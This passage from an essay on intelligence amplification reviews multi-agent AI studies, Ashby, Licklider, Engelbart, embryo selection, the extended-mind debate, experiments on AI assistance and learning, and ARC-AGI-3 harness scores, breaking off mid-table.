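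Those later advances were social because people could not redesign their brains, so they improved how they stored knowledge and worked together instead. AI developers can change the model itself, and often do. The past shows that better organisation can produce large gains, but it gives little reason to expect that the next gains must come that way.

### A society inside one model

Evans and his co-authors also rely on an experiment by Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*. The team, which included Evans and Agüera y Arcas, examined whether the working that reasoning models write out before they answer resembles a conversation.

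The researchers gave 8,262 problems in logic, mathematics, science and other subjects to two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and to ordinary models. Another AI model then read the working and counted four behaviours: asking and answering questions, shifting perspective, setting perspectives against each other, and reconciling them. For working of similar length on the same problems, DeepSeek-R1 was about 35 percentage points more likely than DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary model built on the same base, to ask and answer questions, and 21 points more likely to shift perspective. The AI judge also identified distinct "voices" in the working, with different personalities and expertise. When tested separately on transcripts of human debates without speaker labels, its estimates of the number of speakers correlated at 0.86 with the true number.

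To test whether these behaviours cause better answers, which counting them cannot show, the researchers also intervened in a smaller model derived from DeepSeek-R1. They identified a pattern of internal activity associated with expressions of surprise in conversation, such as "Oh!", and strengthened it while the model worked on 1,024 arithmetic puzzles. Each puzzle required combining a few given numbers to reach a target. Accuracy rose from 27.1% to 54.8%. When they pushed the pattern in the opposite direction, accuracy fell to 23.8%.

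In a third experiment, they trained a small model on the same kind of puzzle and rewarded it for correct answers in the right format. Its accuracy rose from almost zero to about 58%, and questions and conflicts between perspectives became more frequent, although they were not directly rewarded. Before this training, the researchers also had some models learn from examples of dialogue and others from examples of a single voice reasoning. After 40 training steps, the dialogue version had reached about 38% accuracy and the single-voice version 28%. With another small model, the difference grew to 40% against about 18% after 150 steps.

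These results are striking, and the interventions make it hard to dismiss the conversational style as decoration, but it may not amount to a society. A student checking her own homework would also score highly for conflict of perspectives and for questions with answers, because the judge's instructions gave "Wait, that can't be right" as an example of the first and "Let's try X...? This gives us Y" as an example of the second.

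Much of the benefit may come from checking. Strengthening the surprise pattern made the model compare its results with the target nearly six more times per problem. In the researchers' statistical model, verification and three similar habits accounted for about a fifth of the gain in accuracy. They call the rest a direct effect, which means only that the four habits, as the AI judge counted them, did not explain it. Strengthening a randomly chosen conversational pattern beat a random non-conversational one by about four percentage points, a real difference but a small one compared with the 28 points from the surprise pattern.

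Evans and his co-authors write that conversational structure "causally accounts for" the models' advantage on hard reasoning tasks. But the interventions used much smaller models and simple tasks, mainly arithmetic puzzles, while the evidence on harder problems was statistical. Kim, Lai and colleagues are more careful and decline to say whether the models' reasoning is a discussion among simulated people or one mind imagining one.

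All of the supposed voices in the study belonged to one model, so even on the most generous reading, it does not support the conclusion that more powerful AI will need a society of separate agents. If argument between perspectives improves reasoning and one model can produce it, developers have less need for many agents.

### When several AI agents beat one

Researchers can test the value of separate agents more directly by giving a team and a single agent the same task. The comparison is often unfair because a team usually uses more computation, which can also help a single agent. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) gave both the same tools, instructions and total computing budget. When a team split the budget among its members, the single agent got correspondingly more rounds of work.

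They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on most of their six benchmarks, in 260 combinations of model, task and form of organisation. There were four kinds of team. In an independent team, the agents worked separately and the system joined their outputs. In a centralised team, one agent assigned the work and checked it. In a decentralised team, the agents debated until they agreed. A hybrid team had a coordinator but also let members talk to one another. The table compares the average scores of the best and worst kinds of team with those of a single agent.

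| Task | Best kind of team | Worst kind of team |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +81% | +57% |
| Finding information on the web | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line computer tasks | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | −39% | −70% |

These are relative changes. In financial analysis, the average score rose from 34.9% for one agent to 63.1% for a centralised team. In Minecraft planning, it fell from 56.8% for one agent to 17.0% for independent agents.

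The difference fits Bostrom's account of which tasks suit a collective. In financial analysis, several agents could investigate regulatory filings, news and other sources at the same time, whereas a single agent went through them one by one and ran out of budget before it had covered enough. Making an object in Minecraft takes a few steps in a fixed order. A single agent looked up the recipe for a stone wall, moved the materials into place and made the wall. A centralised team assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check supplies that every agent could already see, and a third to make the wall. Their messages used up computation that the task needed.

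Independent agents also amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for centralised teams, on a measure of the extra work that coordination failures caused. Teams failed tasks only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as a single agent, however. The independent teams were also at an unusual disadvantage, because the system joined their outputs together without the comparison or voting that groups often use to correct individual mistakes.

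Kim, Gu and colleagues also conclude that teams tend to do worse than a single agent once that agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. If this holds generally, better models will make teams less useful for any given task, and teams will help mainly with work that is still too hard for one agent. But the threshold comes from only six benchmarks, and it does not fit the office tasks, where a single agent scored 62.9% and decentralised teams did slightly better. The type of task may matter more than how well one agent does. The researchers' formula predicted the best form of organisation in 87% of new cases, but it explained only about 37% of the variation in performance.

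A fixed budget is the right test of whether dividing the work helps, but it leaves out one of the main attractions of a collective, which is that people can add to it. A company with a sufficiently valuable problem may pay for a thousand agents even if each is less efficient than one working alone. But coordination also takes more effort as the group grows. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) measured how many tokens AI agents used while developing applications together. The average per agent was lowest with about eight agents. Beyond that, coordination took up more and more of their effort, and both the average and the total rose. These measurements don't cover the quality of the applications, and a better way of organising the agents might raise the number that can work together before average token use starts to rise. Evans and his co-authors accept that large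 societies of agents will need institutions, with defined roles and rules like those of a court or a market. Human institutions of that kind took centuries to develop, and nobody has yet shown that AI agents can use them to coordinate on anything like the scale of billions.

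## Intelligence amplification: what is amplified and how

Intelligence amplification means raising people's effective intelligence through tools, training, organisation or biological change. Better organisation improves a group, while the other methods work on one person at a time, either by supplying something to think with or by changing the brain. Erler and Müller reserve "enhancement" for gains that alter how the person functions, and call the wider category "intellectual augmentation". Amplification could lead to an intelligence explosion if amplified people were better at producing the next improvement.

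### Ashby's selection amplifier

*Design for an Intelligence Amplifier* (1956), by the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby, compares amplifying intelligence to amplifying physical power. The Romans might have tried to solve their engineering problems by breeding stronger slaves, but the real advance came with the steam engine. By Ashby's time, a workman with about a tenth of a horsepower in his muscles could command a thousand horsepower. Ashby thought that waiting for a cleverer leader was as hopeless as breeding stronger slaves, because intelligence tests had found few people with IQs above 150 and none above 200. An amplifier as powerful as the workman's, he wrote, would give its user an IQ of a million. The comparison with engines is more useful than that figure, which means little because IQ is a relative score.

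Ashby argued that solving a problem means selecting an answer from the possible ones. Producing possibilities is easy. The equation cos²x + sin²x = 1 has 13 symbols, and if each could be any of 50, there are about 2⁷³ strings of that length. Ashby calculated that the molecules in a cubic centimetre of air produce this equation over a hundred thousand times a second, if one reads their left and right turns as a code. But they produce false equations just as readily. A child who learns mathematics stops writing the false ones, and Ashby thought a genius is likewise remarkable for the ability to discard possibilities.

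Ashby raised an objection to his own idea: a critic might say that a machine can select only what its designer made it select. He compared this critic to a medieval engineer, who might have concluded that no machine could amplify a man's power because a lever multiplies force but does no more work than is put into it. Ashby replied with the example of a stoker, who does a little work shovelling coal into a furnace and thereby keeps every wheel in a factory turning. The extra energy comes from the coal rather than being created at either stage.

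Selection can work in two stages as well. Suppose a man who knows two plumbers decides to telephone Green rather than Brown. This is a one-bit selection, since a bit is the amount of selection needed to choose between two options. His secretary then finds Green's number among 50,000 in the directory, a selection of 15.6 bits. His one-bit choice determined her 15.6-bit selection, and the people who compiled the directory supplied the rest of the selection.

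### Twenty bits from ten

Each extra bit doubles the number of options one can choose from, so picking one option in a million takes log₂ 1,000,000, or about 20 bits. Suppose an engineer is looking for the one design in a million that will work. If her instructions about size, material and cost supply 10 bits, they reduce the million designs to about 1,000,000 / 1,024, or 977, and her machine has to supply the other 10 bits.

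The machine might get the ten bits from rules its builders put in, from records of earlier designs, or from testing designs to see which fail. It could also toss a coin ten times. Ashby counts that as selection because it reduces many options to one, but the machine would pick the working design only about once in a thousand attempts. To solve the problem, the machine needs ten bits that carry information about which designs work.

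No clever arrangement of the machine's parts can avoid this requirement, as the law of requisite variety shows. Ashby set out the law in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) for regulators, devices that respond to disturbances in order to keep some outcome steady. If the regulator always made the same response, and each disturbance then led to a different outcome, the law would be

V_O ≥ V_D − V_R.

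V_D is the variety of the disturbances, V_R that of the regulator's responses and V_O that of the outcomes, all in bits. With 20 bits of disturbance and 10 bits of response, the outcomes must still vary by at least 10 bits. This is because if 2²⁰ disturbances share 2¹⁰ responses, at least one response must be used for 1,024 disturbances, which lead to 1,024 different outcomes. Likewise, 1,024 possible sets of instructions cannot single out each of a million designs.

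Because the law rests on counting, no new material or circuit could overturn it. Ashby compared it to the conservation of energy, which rules out creating energy from nothing but allows it to be supplied from outside. One of his examples is a water bath whose temperature needs correcting 100 times a day for a year, which takes 36,500 one-bit decisions to heat or cool. If its owner can build a thermostat with 1,000 bits of selection, the thermostat provides about 36 times as much selection as the owner put in. The additional selection comes from the thermostat's measurements of the water. The gain also depends on repetition, since a thermostat that made only one correction would provide one bit of selection for the 1,000 used to build it.

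Getting information by trial can take a long time. If the engineer's machine tests its 977 designs one by one, it will need about 490 tests on average. If each test can show which half of the remaining designs contains the right one, ten tests are enough. Ashby imagined looking for a single atom among 10⁷³. Checking a million atoms a second would take far longer than the age of the universe, but halving the set once a second would find the atom in just over four minutes.

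Halving works only if there is a way to test a whole group at once. Another shortcut is to solve a problem in parts. Ashby considered a system with 1,000 settings, each with 100 possible values. There are 10²⁰⁰⁰ combinations, but if each setting can be chosen independently, 100,000 tests are enough. He had reason to think that social and economic problems often divide up in this way, though he admitted that nobody had explored the question properly. But the best answers to his own sample questions, about wages, investment and the balance between coal and oil, probably depend on one another.

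Ashby wanted his amplifier for these problems. The homeostat was already a small version of it. This machine had four linked boxes and tried settings from a table of about 300,000 random ones until its four needles came to rest in the centre. Ashby proposed setting conditions for a whole society, such as fewer than 100,000 people unemployed and fewer than ten violent crimes a week, and letting a machine reject one arrangement after another until it found a stable one that met them. The machine could run most of its trials on a model, but somebody would have to gather a great deal of accurate information about the economy to build that model. The conditions also cover only a small part of what people want, so a police state might satisfy them all.

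Once somebody has built such a solver, it works without its user. Most people would now call it artificial intelligence.

### Licklider's partnership

The American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider, in *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), wanted computers to take part in a person's thinking as it happened. He took the term "symbiosis" from biology, where it means two different organisms living in close association, such as the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it. At that time, a person with a problem had to formulate it completely, wait for a programmer and then wait for the computer. Licklider pointed out that this was too slow for directing a battle, which a general would lose before the second step of planning.

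In 1957 J. C. R. Licklider kept a record of his working hours. About 85% of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think: searching for information, calculating, plotting graphs or telling an assistant how to plot them. Once, when he wanted to compare six experiments that had used different measures of noise, he spent several hours converting the figures and then a few seconds comparing them.

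If a computer had done all this preparation instantly, Licklider would have finished the same work in 15% of the time, or about 6.7 times as fast. The figure is based only on his timing of his own work, a sample he knew was inadequate, but it probably understates what he stood to gain. He noticed that he had often chosen what to work on by how much clerical labour it needed, so a computer would have let him attempt different problems as well as finish the old ones sooner.

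He expected people to set the goals, ask the questions, propose hypotheses and judge the results. They would also handle rare situations that no program covered. The computer would turn hypotheses into models, test them against data and do the routine work between decisions. This division reflected what people and computers each did well in 1960, when computers were fast and accurate but could do only what someone had programmed in advance.

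Licklider did not expect the partnership between people and computers to last. To avoid an argument with AI enthusiasts, he conceded that machines alone would dominate thinking in the distant future. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines would do little militarily significant thinking on their own before 1980. Licklider thought this left about five years to develop the partnership and 15 to use it, though he added that the 15 might be 10 or 500.

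### Engelbart's architect and his feedback loop

Douglas Engelbart's *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962) took a wider view of what to improve. Engelbart, an American engineer later known for inventing the computer mouse, wanted to increase people's ability to understand complex situations and solve the problems in them. He observed that people tackle such problems by combining their innate abilities with artefacts, from pencils to computers; language, including the concepts they use to divide up the world; methodology, their ways of organising work; and training in all of these. He therefore wanted to improve the whole system of a trained person together with their artefacts, language and methodology.

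Engelbart illustrates this with an imaginary architect designing a building for a steep hillside. The architect works at a screen about three feet across, controlled by a computer that Engelbart calls the "clerk". The screen shows the site, with the road above it and the trees that are to stay. When the architect enters a reference line, an excavation appears in the hillside. He adds a floor slab and concrete walls, looks at the result, and moves the whole structure about five feet. He then checks whether sunlight reflected from the windows could dazzle drivers, and the clerk calculates that one window will throw a strong reflection onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings. He also enters the daily routines of the people who will use the building, and the clerk works out where they will get in one another's way. The finished design and the reasoning behind it go onto a tape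 that the builder or the client can explore and annotate.

An architect in 1962 could have calculated the reflection by hand, but might not have bothered to do it for every window and season. In Ashby's terms, the computer clerk helps to reject bad designs. But it checks for glare only because the architect knows that glare matters, and someone without his training would benefit much less from the same machine.

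Engelbart's plan for building such systems made amplification a feedback loop. He recommended making the quickest gains first and using the extra effectiveness to pursue the next ones. The first prototype would therefore help programmers, who would have to build the later versions. He also expected an improvement in one part of the system to prompt improvements in others. For example, a new display might make a new notation practical, and that notation might lead to a better method.

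In Good's loop, a more intelligent machine takes over the design work each round, whereas in Engelbart's the same people stay in charge, so any work they cannot do faster limits the loop's speed. Suppose each new version of a programming system takes a year: six months to program it, and six to decide what to build and learn to use it. If the first version doubles programming speed, the next takes nine months. Even with instant programming, a round takes six months unless the other work speeds up too. Better methods could shorten some of that work, but Engelbart stressed that the human mind learns in small steps, each of which depends on earlier ones.

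### Choosing among embryos

Biological amplification would change the person instead. The best-studied proposal is embryo selection, in which a clinic creates several embryos by in vitro fertilisation, reads their DNA and implants the one with the highest predicted intelligence. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom's *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014) estimates the gains by assuming that predicted IQs among one couple's embryos follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 7.5 points. The expected gain is 7.5 points times the number of standard deviations by which the best of n embryos exceeds the mean, on average.

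That spread of 7.5 points is generous, because it requires a genetic score that explains half of the variation in IQ. About half of the relevant genetic variation in a population lies between children of the same parents. If a score explains a share r² of the variation in IQ, which has a standard deviation of 15, its predictions for siblings therefore have a standard deviation of 15 × √(r²/2), which equals 7.5 when r² is 0.5. In 2018, James Lee and colleagues studied the genetics of education in 1.1 million people and reported scores that explained 7–10% of the variation in cognitive performance. The last column of the table applies the formula to a score that explains 10%.

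| Embryos to choose from | Expected lead of the best, in standard deviations | Gain estimated by Shulman and Bostrom | Gain if the score explains 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 4.2 points | 1.9 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 11.5 points | 5.2 points |
| 100 | 2.51 | 18.8 points | 8.4 points |

Even the last column is probably too high, because such scores partly reflect differences in family background, which don't help distinguish siblings. In *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (2019), Ehud Karavani and colleagues put the average gain at about 2.5 IQ points with the technology of the time. Larger genetic studies can improve the scores, but the gain rises only with the square root of the variation explained, so doubling the gain requires a score that explains four times as much. More embryos help even less. Going from 10 to 100 adds about one standard deviation,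 and few couples could produce 100.

Selection could be repeated in each generation, but a child chosen today will not be doing research for about 25 years, while AI developers release new models within months. Shulman and Bostrom also discussed shortening the biological cycle by making eggs and sperm from the stem cells of selected embryos and combining them in the laboratory to produce the next set. Ten rounds of choosing one embryo in ten might raise IQ by up to 130 points, though they expected diminishing returns to keep the total below that. The final embryo would still have to grow up before it could help improve the method. Hutter thinks that physical and biological limits probably rule out a singularity, which he defines as infinite change in finite time, based on drugs or genetic engineering. People could still become far more intelligent without reaching that point.

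### Whether amplification is a lasting route

Vinge argued in 1993 that amplification could lead to superhuman intelligence and would very likely be an easier route to it than AI alone. He reasoned that evolution has already solved the hardest problems of building a mind, so building on people ought to be easier than working out what they are and then building a machine that matches them. He also thought amplification was already well under way without its developers noticing, since every improvement in finding or sharing information adds to natural intelligence. He guessed that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could already get full marks on any written intelligence test.

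Vinge's proposals ranged from chess tournaments for teams of people and computers to direct connections with the brain. He wrote that a link carrying only 100 bits a second would be valuable to stroke patients, and that one through the optic nerve might carry a million, but only if engineers understood the fine structure of vision and could place a web of electrodes very precisely. Progress on such links has been slower than progress in AI. Erler and Müller describe devices that let people with paralysis control tablets and wheelchairs by thought, and headbands meant to monitor students' attention, though researchers have questioned their reliability. They also mention Elon Musk's ambition to reach superhuman intelligence through brain implants, but note that it is much less clear how he would do it. Vinge seems to have been wrong that amplifying human intelligence would be easier than building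 AI, at least for brain interfaces. Networks and software have amplified people much more than brain interfaces have, but they have also helped to build AI.

Vinge had hoped that amplification would be safer than AI but concluded that he could not be sure. One of his reviewers objected that amplifying individuals would create a "rather sinister elite". Vinge added that people evolved to be competitive over millions of years, so a mind built from scratch might be kinder than an amplified human.

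Hutter doubts that amplified people could last, because a brain has a fixed capacity while the technology attached to it can keep growing. If the combination explodes in intelligence, the explosion happens in the artificial part, and the biological brain eventually becomes superfluous. He therefore expects amplification through computer interfaces to work only until it breaks down or the extended human has in effect become software.

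The arithmetic supports his view. Suppose the brain does nine-tenths of the work at first and its output stays the same, while the artificial part's output doubles every year. After ten years the brain does less than 1% of the work. But a small share can still be necessary. In Ashby's example, the man who wants a plumber supplies one bit and his secretary 15.6, and without his bit she would not know whom to call. The brain becomes superfluous only when the machine can supply the human contribution as well. A good enough machine could probably judge which theory is worth testing. It is less clear that it could decide what the person wants, though a person who contributed only that decision would be directing the system's intelligence without adding to it.

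In 2005, two amateurs with three ordinary computers won a chess tournament open to any combination of people and machines, in which grandmasters with computers also took part. Garry Kasparov later attributed the win to their better method of working with the machines, which is what Engelbart would have predicted. Since then, chess programs have become so strong that a human partner can add very little, which fits Hutter's view. Chess has a fixed goal, so no one has to decide what counts as winning. Partnerships between people and machines may last longer in work where people disagree about the goal.

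Hutter's conclusion is compatible with much of what Vinge claimed. Amplification could lead to superhuman intelligence without being permanent, since amplified people might build their replacements before becoming superfluous. One of Vinge's own precedents fits this pattern. He cited the chemist Graham Cairns-Smith's speculation that biological life began as an adjunct to a more primitive kind based on growing crystals, which would mean that the adjunct took over. But Vinge's best hope was that humans would become their own successors, which would require whatever survives to still be, in some sense, the original person.

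## Whether a person or model with a tool is more intelligent

Almost anyone with a pocket calculator can multiply 386 by 47 and get 18,142 within seconds. We could say that the calculator has made its user better at arithmetic, or that it has done the arithmetic for her. Which description we choose matters for intelligence amplification, because most of what has amplified people so far, from written tables to web search, works much as the calculator does. The same problem arises for AI models, because their scores can depend heavily on the harness around them.

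### What is left when the tool is gone

Erler and Müller count a technology as an enhancement if it takes some part of a person's functioning beyond the normal range, or gives the person an ability that people normally lack. A mere tool improves the result without changing how the person functions. By this definition, a calculator isn't an enhancement, because it does the multiplication for its user and doesn't change the user's mathematical ability. Erler and Müller still count it as intellectual augmentation, their wider category.

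That category is deliberately broad. It would include both an implant that stimulated the brain to concentrate and a headset that only warned its wearer when her attention wandered. Erler and Müller suspect that the AI decision aids likely to arrive first will augment people without enhancing them.

One way to apply the test is to take the tool away and see what has changed. Gavriel Salomon, David Perkins and Tamar Globerson's *Partners in Cognition* (1991) distinguishes effects *with* a technology, which people achieve while they use it, from effects *of* a technology, which remain in them afterwards. A calculator has a large effect while a pupil is using it, but its lasting effect could be good or bad. A pupil who uses it to check her own long multiplication may improve, while one who never multiplies by hand will probably get slower at it.

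Removing the tool doesn't settle every case, though. Suppose a surgeon implanted a chip that multiplied numbers, so that the answers came to the patient's mind. Most people would say that her functioning had changed, yet she would lose the skill if the surgeon took the chip out, just as she would if she left a calculator at home. If the chip changes her and the calculator doesn't, the reason must be where the device is or how she gets its answers.

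### Otto's notebook

Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in *The Extended Mind* (1998) that a process can count as part of a person's thinking whether it happens inside or outside the head. One of their examples is the video game Tetris, in which players rotate falling shapes to fit them into gaps. Rotating a shape through 90 degrees in the imagination takes about a second. Using a button to rotate it on the screen takes about 0.3 seconds, including the time to choose the button, and players often do this to find out whether the shape will fit. Clark and Chalmers argued that if a future player had an implant that did the same job at the same speed, we would call its work part of her thinking, and they saw no good reason to treat the button differently.

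The general rule, which philosophers call the parity principle, is that something outside the head is part of a person's cognitive process while it does a job we would readily call cognitive if it were done inside the head.

Their best-known example applies the rule to belief. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he learns in a notebook that he carries everywhere. He hears about the same exhibition, looks up the address and goes. We explain Inga's trip partly by her belief about the address, which she had before she called it to mind. Clark and Chalmers explain Otto's trip the same way and say he believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before he opened the notebook.

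Clark and Chalmers rejected the objection that Otto believed only that the address was in his notebook. Nobody describes Inga as believing that the address is in her memory and then looking for it there. They thought the extra step was equally unnecessary for Otto, who uses his notebook as unreflectively as she uses her memory.

Clark and Chalmers did not want every scrap of paper to count as part of a person's mind. Otto's notebook is a constant in his life, he can easily get at its contents, and he trusts what he finds there. He also accepted each entry in the past, though Clark and Chalmers were unsure whether to require that. Clark's 2010 version, as Erler and Müller report it, omits the condition about past acceptance. It requires that the resource be reliably available and typically used, that the person accept its information more or less automatically, and that the information be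 easy to reach when needed.

### Being coupled to a mind and being part of one

Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa replied in *The Bounds of Cognition* (2001) and later work that this confuses interacting with a mind with being part of it. Otto's brain interacts constantly with his notebook, but that does not make the notebook part of his mind. The metal strip in a thermostat bends because the air in the room warms, but the bending does not extend into the air. They also mocked the inference with a joke about a pencil that thinks two and two make four because it is coupled to a mathematician.

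They also gave their own account of what makes a process cognitive, based on where its meaning comes from and how it works. The marks in Otto's notebook mean something only because people have agreed to use them that way, while thoughts, they held, do not get their meaning from convention. People who memorise a list also tend to recall the first and last items better than the middle ones, but a notebook shows no such pattern. A psychologist who studied memory and notebooks together would find few laws that covered both.

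Clark answered that nobody had claimed that pencils think, but that a pencil, like a single nerve cell, could be part of a system that does. If the notebook's job is cognitive, that is because the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga. The coupling determines only whose memory it is. Memory also needn't show human patterns of recall, since a Martian who remembered every item on a list equally well would still be remembering.

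The reply answers the objection about the pencil, but the point about psychological laws is harder to dismiss. Whether the two kinds of memory are alike depends on what one wants to explain or predict. Knowing that the address was available to Otto is enough to explain why he walked to 53rd Street. But predicting what he will forget, or what happens when he leaves his coat in a restaurant, requires knowing that half of his memory is on paper.

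The dispute matters less for measuring intelligence than its length suggests. Both sides accept that Otto can do things with his notebook that he cannot do without it, and they would agree on his score in either condition. They disagree about whether the higher score belongs to Otto or to a larger system that includes him.

### A search engine and an AI assistant

In 1998, Clark and Chalmers thought the internet would fail their conditions for most people. A smartphone now meets two of them well, since its owner nearly always has it and can search in seconds. The condition that people accept the information automatically is still a problem, because someone who compares four websites before she believes any of them doesn't meet it. Without that condition, we would have to say she already believes what is on all four, even where they contradict one another.

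An AI assistant can come closer to being part of its user's mind. Erler and Müller imagine a man called Theodore who carries an AI adviser on moral questions wherever he goes and always takes its advice without hesitation. By Clark's conditions, the adviser is an extension of Theodore's mind, so when it reasons about ethics, he does too. They add that this conclusion depends on the extended mind thesis, which is controversial.

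A careless user who believes whatever her assistant produces meets the condition about trust, but a careful user who checks the answers does not, even though she will probably end up with fewer mistakes. Automatic trust is reasonable for ordinary memory, because Inga has no practical alternative to relying on hers, but it is a poor guide to which of two people uses an assistant more intelligently.

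Otto wrote the address in his notebook himself, while Theodore's adviser may work through a dilemma that Theodore has never considered. The parity principle seems to give the adviser a stronger claim than the notebook to be part of its user's mind, since we would certainly call such work reasoning if it happened in his head. But Adams and Aizawa's side can now reply that the work, if it is reasoning at all, may be the assistant's reasoning, just as a client who follows her accountant's advice has not done the accounts herself. Clark and Chalmers did allow for minds that extend into other people, and suggested that a waiter who remembers a regular customer's favourite meals might store some of the customer's beliefs. Still, the more an assistant can do alone, the more it and its user resemble a small group, and a group can become more capable without any of its members doing so.

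Erler and Müller are more concerned about what happens to Theodore. If he leaves his retirement savings to a trusted adviser because investment bores him, they don't object to his investment skills staying undeveloped. But if he can only repeat his adviser's reasons for a weighty moral choice, they think he has failed to develop an important part of himself, and whatever skill he had may decline. They prefer an adviser that would question him until he reached a sounder view of his own. Such a device might pass the altered-functioning test, because he could keep the benefit after switching it off.

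### Tests with and without help

Several research teams have made that comparison with pupils and professionals. In *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (2024), Hamsa Bastani and colleagues tested nearly 1,000 pupils at a high school in Turkey in the autumn of 2023. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher went over a mathematics topic, the pupils practised on problems, and then they took an exam without help. During practice, one group had only books and notes. Another had an ordinary chatbot that ran on GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. A third had a tutoring version of the chatbot, which was given the correct solutions and instructions from teachers to provide hints rather than answers.

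| Group | Practice score compared with books only | Exam score compared with books only |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Tutoring version | 127% higher | About the same |

During practice, the pupils with the tutor appeared more than twice as good at mathematics as those with books, but the difference disappeared once the tutor was taken away. The pupils with the ordinary chatbot ended up worse off than if they had never used it, probably because many of them just asked it for answers. The chatbot solved only about half of the problems correctly. By the altered-functioning test, neither version enhanced the pupils.

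Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin found a similar loss among adults in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026). They asked 52 software developers, most of them early in their careers, to complete tasks with an unfamiliar programming library, and gave half of them an assistant based on GPT-4o. The developers who used the assistant averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, while the others averaged 67%. The assistant's users finished the tasks only about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily be chance. Those who asked it for explanations tended to do better on the quiz than those who had it write the code.

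Both experiments used models that are now well out of date. A stronger model would make fewer errors, so scores with help should be higher today. Scores without help may not improve, because the loss seems to come from skipping practice, and a better assistant makes that more tempting. The results for the tutor and for developers who asked for explanations suggest that how people use a model matters at least as much as how good it is.

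People may not notice the difference between what they know and what they can look up. *Searching for Explanations* (Fisher, Goddu and Keil, 2015) reports nine experiments on this. Some participants looked up answers online to questions such as how a zip works, while others answered without the internet. All of them then rated how well they could explain unrelated matters, such as how tornadoes form. The searchers gave themselves higher ratings. The effect remained when the other group read the same explanations without searching for them, and even when the searches turned up nothing useful. It did not extend to questions about the participants' own lives, which no website could answer.

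A defender of the extended mind could say that the searchers were right, because people with web access can explain tornadoes, but the searchers seem to have credited the extra knowledge to their own brains. In another of the experiments, participants chose the brain scan they thought would resemble their own while they answered, and those who had been searching chose scans with more activity. The experiments measured how much people thought they knew, not how much they did know, but a few minutes of reading about zips is very unlikely to have taught anyone much about the weather.

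### Whether the pair beats its better half

A person with a tool can outperform the same person alone and still do worse than the tool alone. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone compared all three in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), which pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI performed 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than people or AI alone, whichever did better.

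The average combines different results, depending on whether people or the AI did better alone. Where people were better, the combination beat them by 0.46, but where the AI was better, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. In an experiment on identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the combination 90%. In one on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the combination 69%. This is probably because people who know a subject well can tell when to overrule the AI, while people who don't will sometimes overrule it when it is right.

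In most of the experiments, people chose among fixed options, often with help from a simple classifying program that was far less capable than a current model. Only about a tenth of the comparisons involved creating something, such as writing. The combinations did better on those tasks, but there were too few cases for the gain to be statistically reliable. As models overtake people at more tasks, people should more often make the pair perform worse than the model alone, which fits Hutter's expectation that the human part will become superfluous.

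Manual work can reverse the problem, because the model can provide a great deal of information about the work but cannot do it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), by Shen Zhou Hong and colleagues, reports a randomised trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience. Between June and August 2025, all of them attempted a series of laboratory tasks with internet access, and 77 could also use the leading language models. Four of those 77 (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the other 76 (6.6%).

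That result shows no sign of a benefit, but so few people finished that the trial could easily have missed one. The group with models did somewhat better on four of the five tasks. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of them succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that the models made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62 times. The same models scored very well on written biology tests, so those tests were a poor guide to what a beginner could do with a model's help. Later models might help beginners more, but showing that would require a trial with the systems of 2026.

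METR ran into a different obstacle when it repeated an experiment with stronger AI tools. In early 2025, it had asked 16 experienced programmers to do 246 tasks on software they knew well, with AI allowed on a random selection. They took 19% longer when they could use AI, but afterwards believed it had made them 20% faster. In the second round, which METR reported on in February 2026, programmers from the original group took about 18% less time with AI than without it, with an uncertainty range from 38% less to 9% more. However, many programmers had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. This probably made the tools look less useful than they were, and it may soon be hard to find out how such programmers work without AI.

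### One AI model with two scores

Researchers can remove an AI model's harness more easily than they can take AI away from a programmer, but they still have to decide what counts as the model. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for the same model on the same day, 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

The test is a collection of small games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. It rewards economy. As *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the test, explains, the score for a completed level is

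S = min(1.15, h / a)²,

where a is the number of actions the AI took and h the number taken by a middling human among those who finished the level. An AI that needs 100 actions where the human needed ten scores (10/100)², or 1%. Later levels count for more, so in a five-level game the last is worth a third of the total. A score of 62.7% is therefore not the share of games that Astra won. A system could get about that much by finishing every level with 26% more actions than the human standard. It could also get 66.7% by matching the standard on four levels and failing the fifth.

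Each move in a game is a separate request to the model, so the harness determines what information is available to the model at the next move. With the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra keeps only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves Astra's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses the record of a long game when space runs short. ARC Prize ran both harnesses at six settings for how much the model reasons before it acts.

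| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
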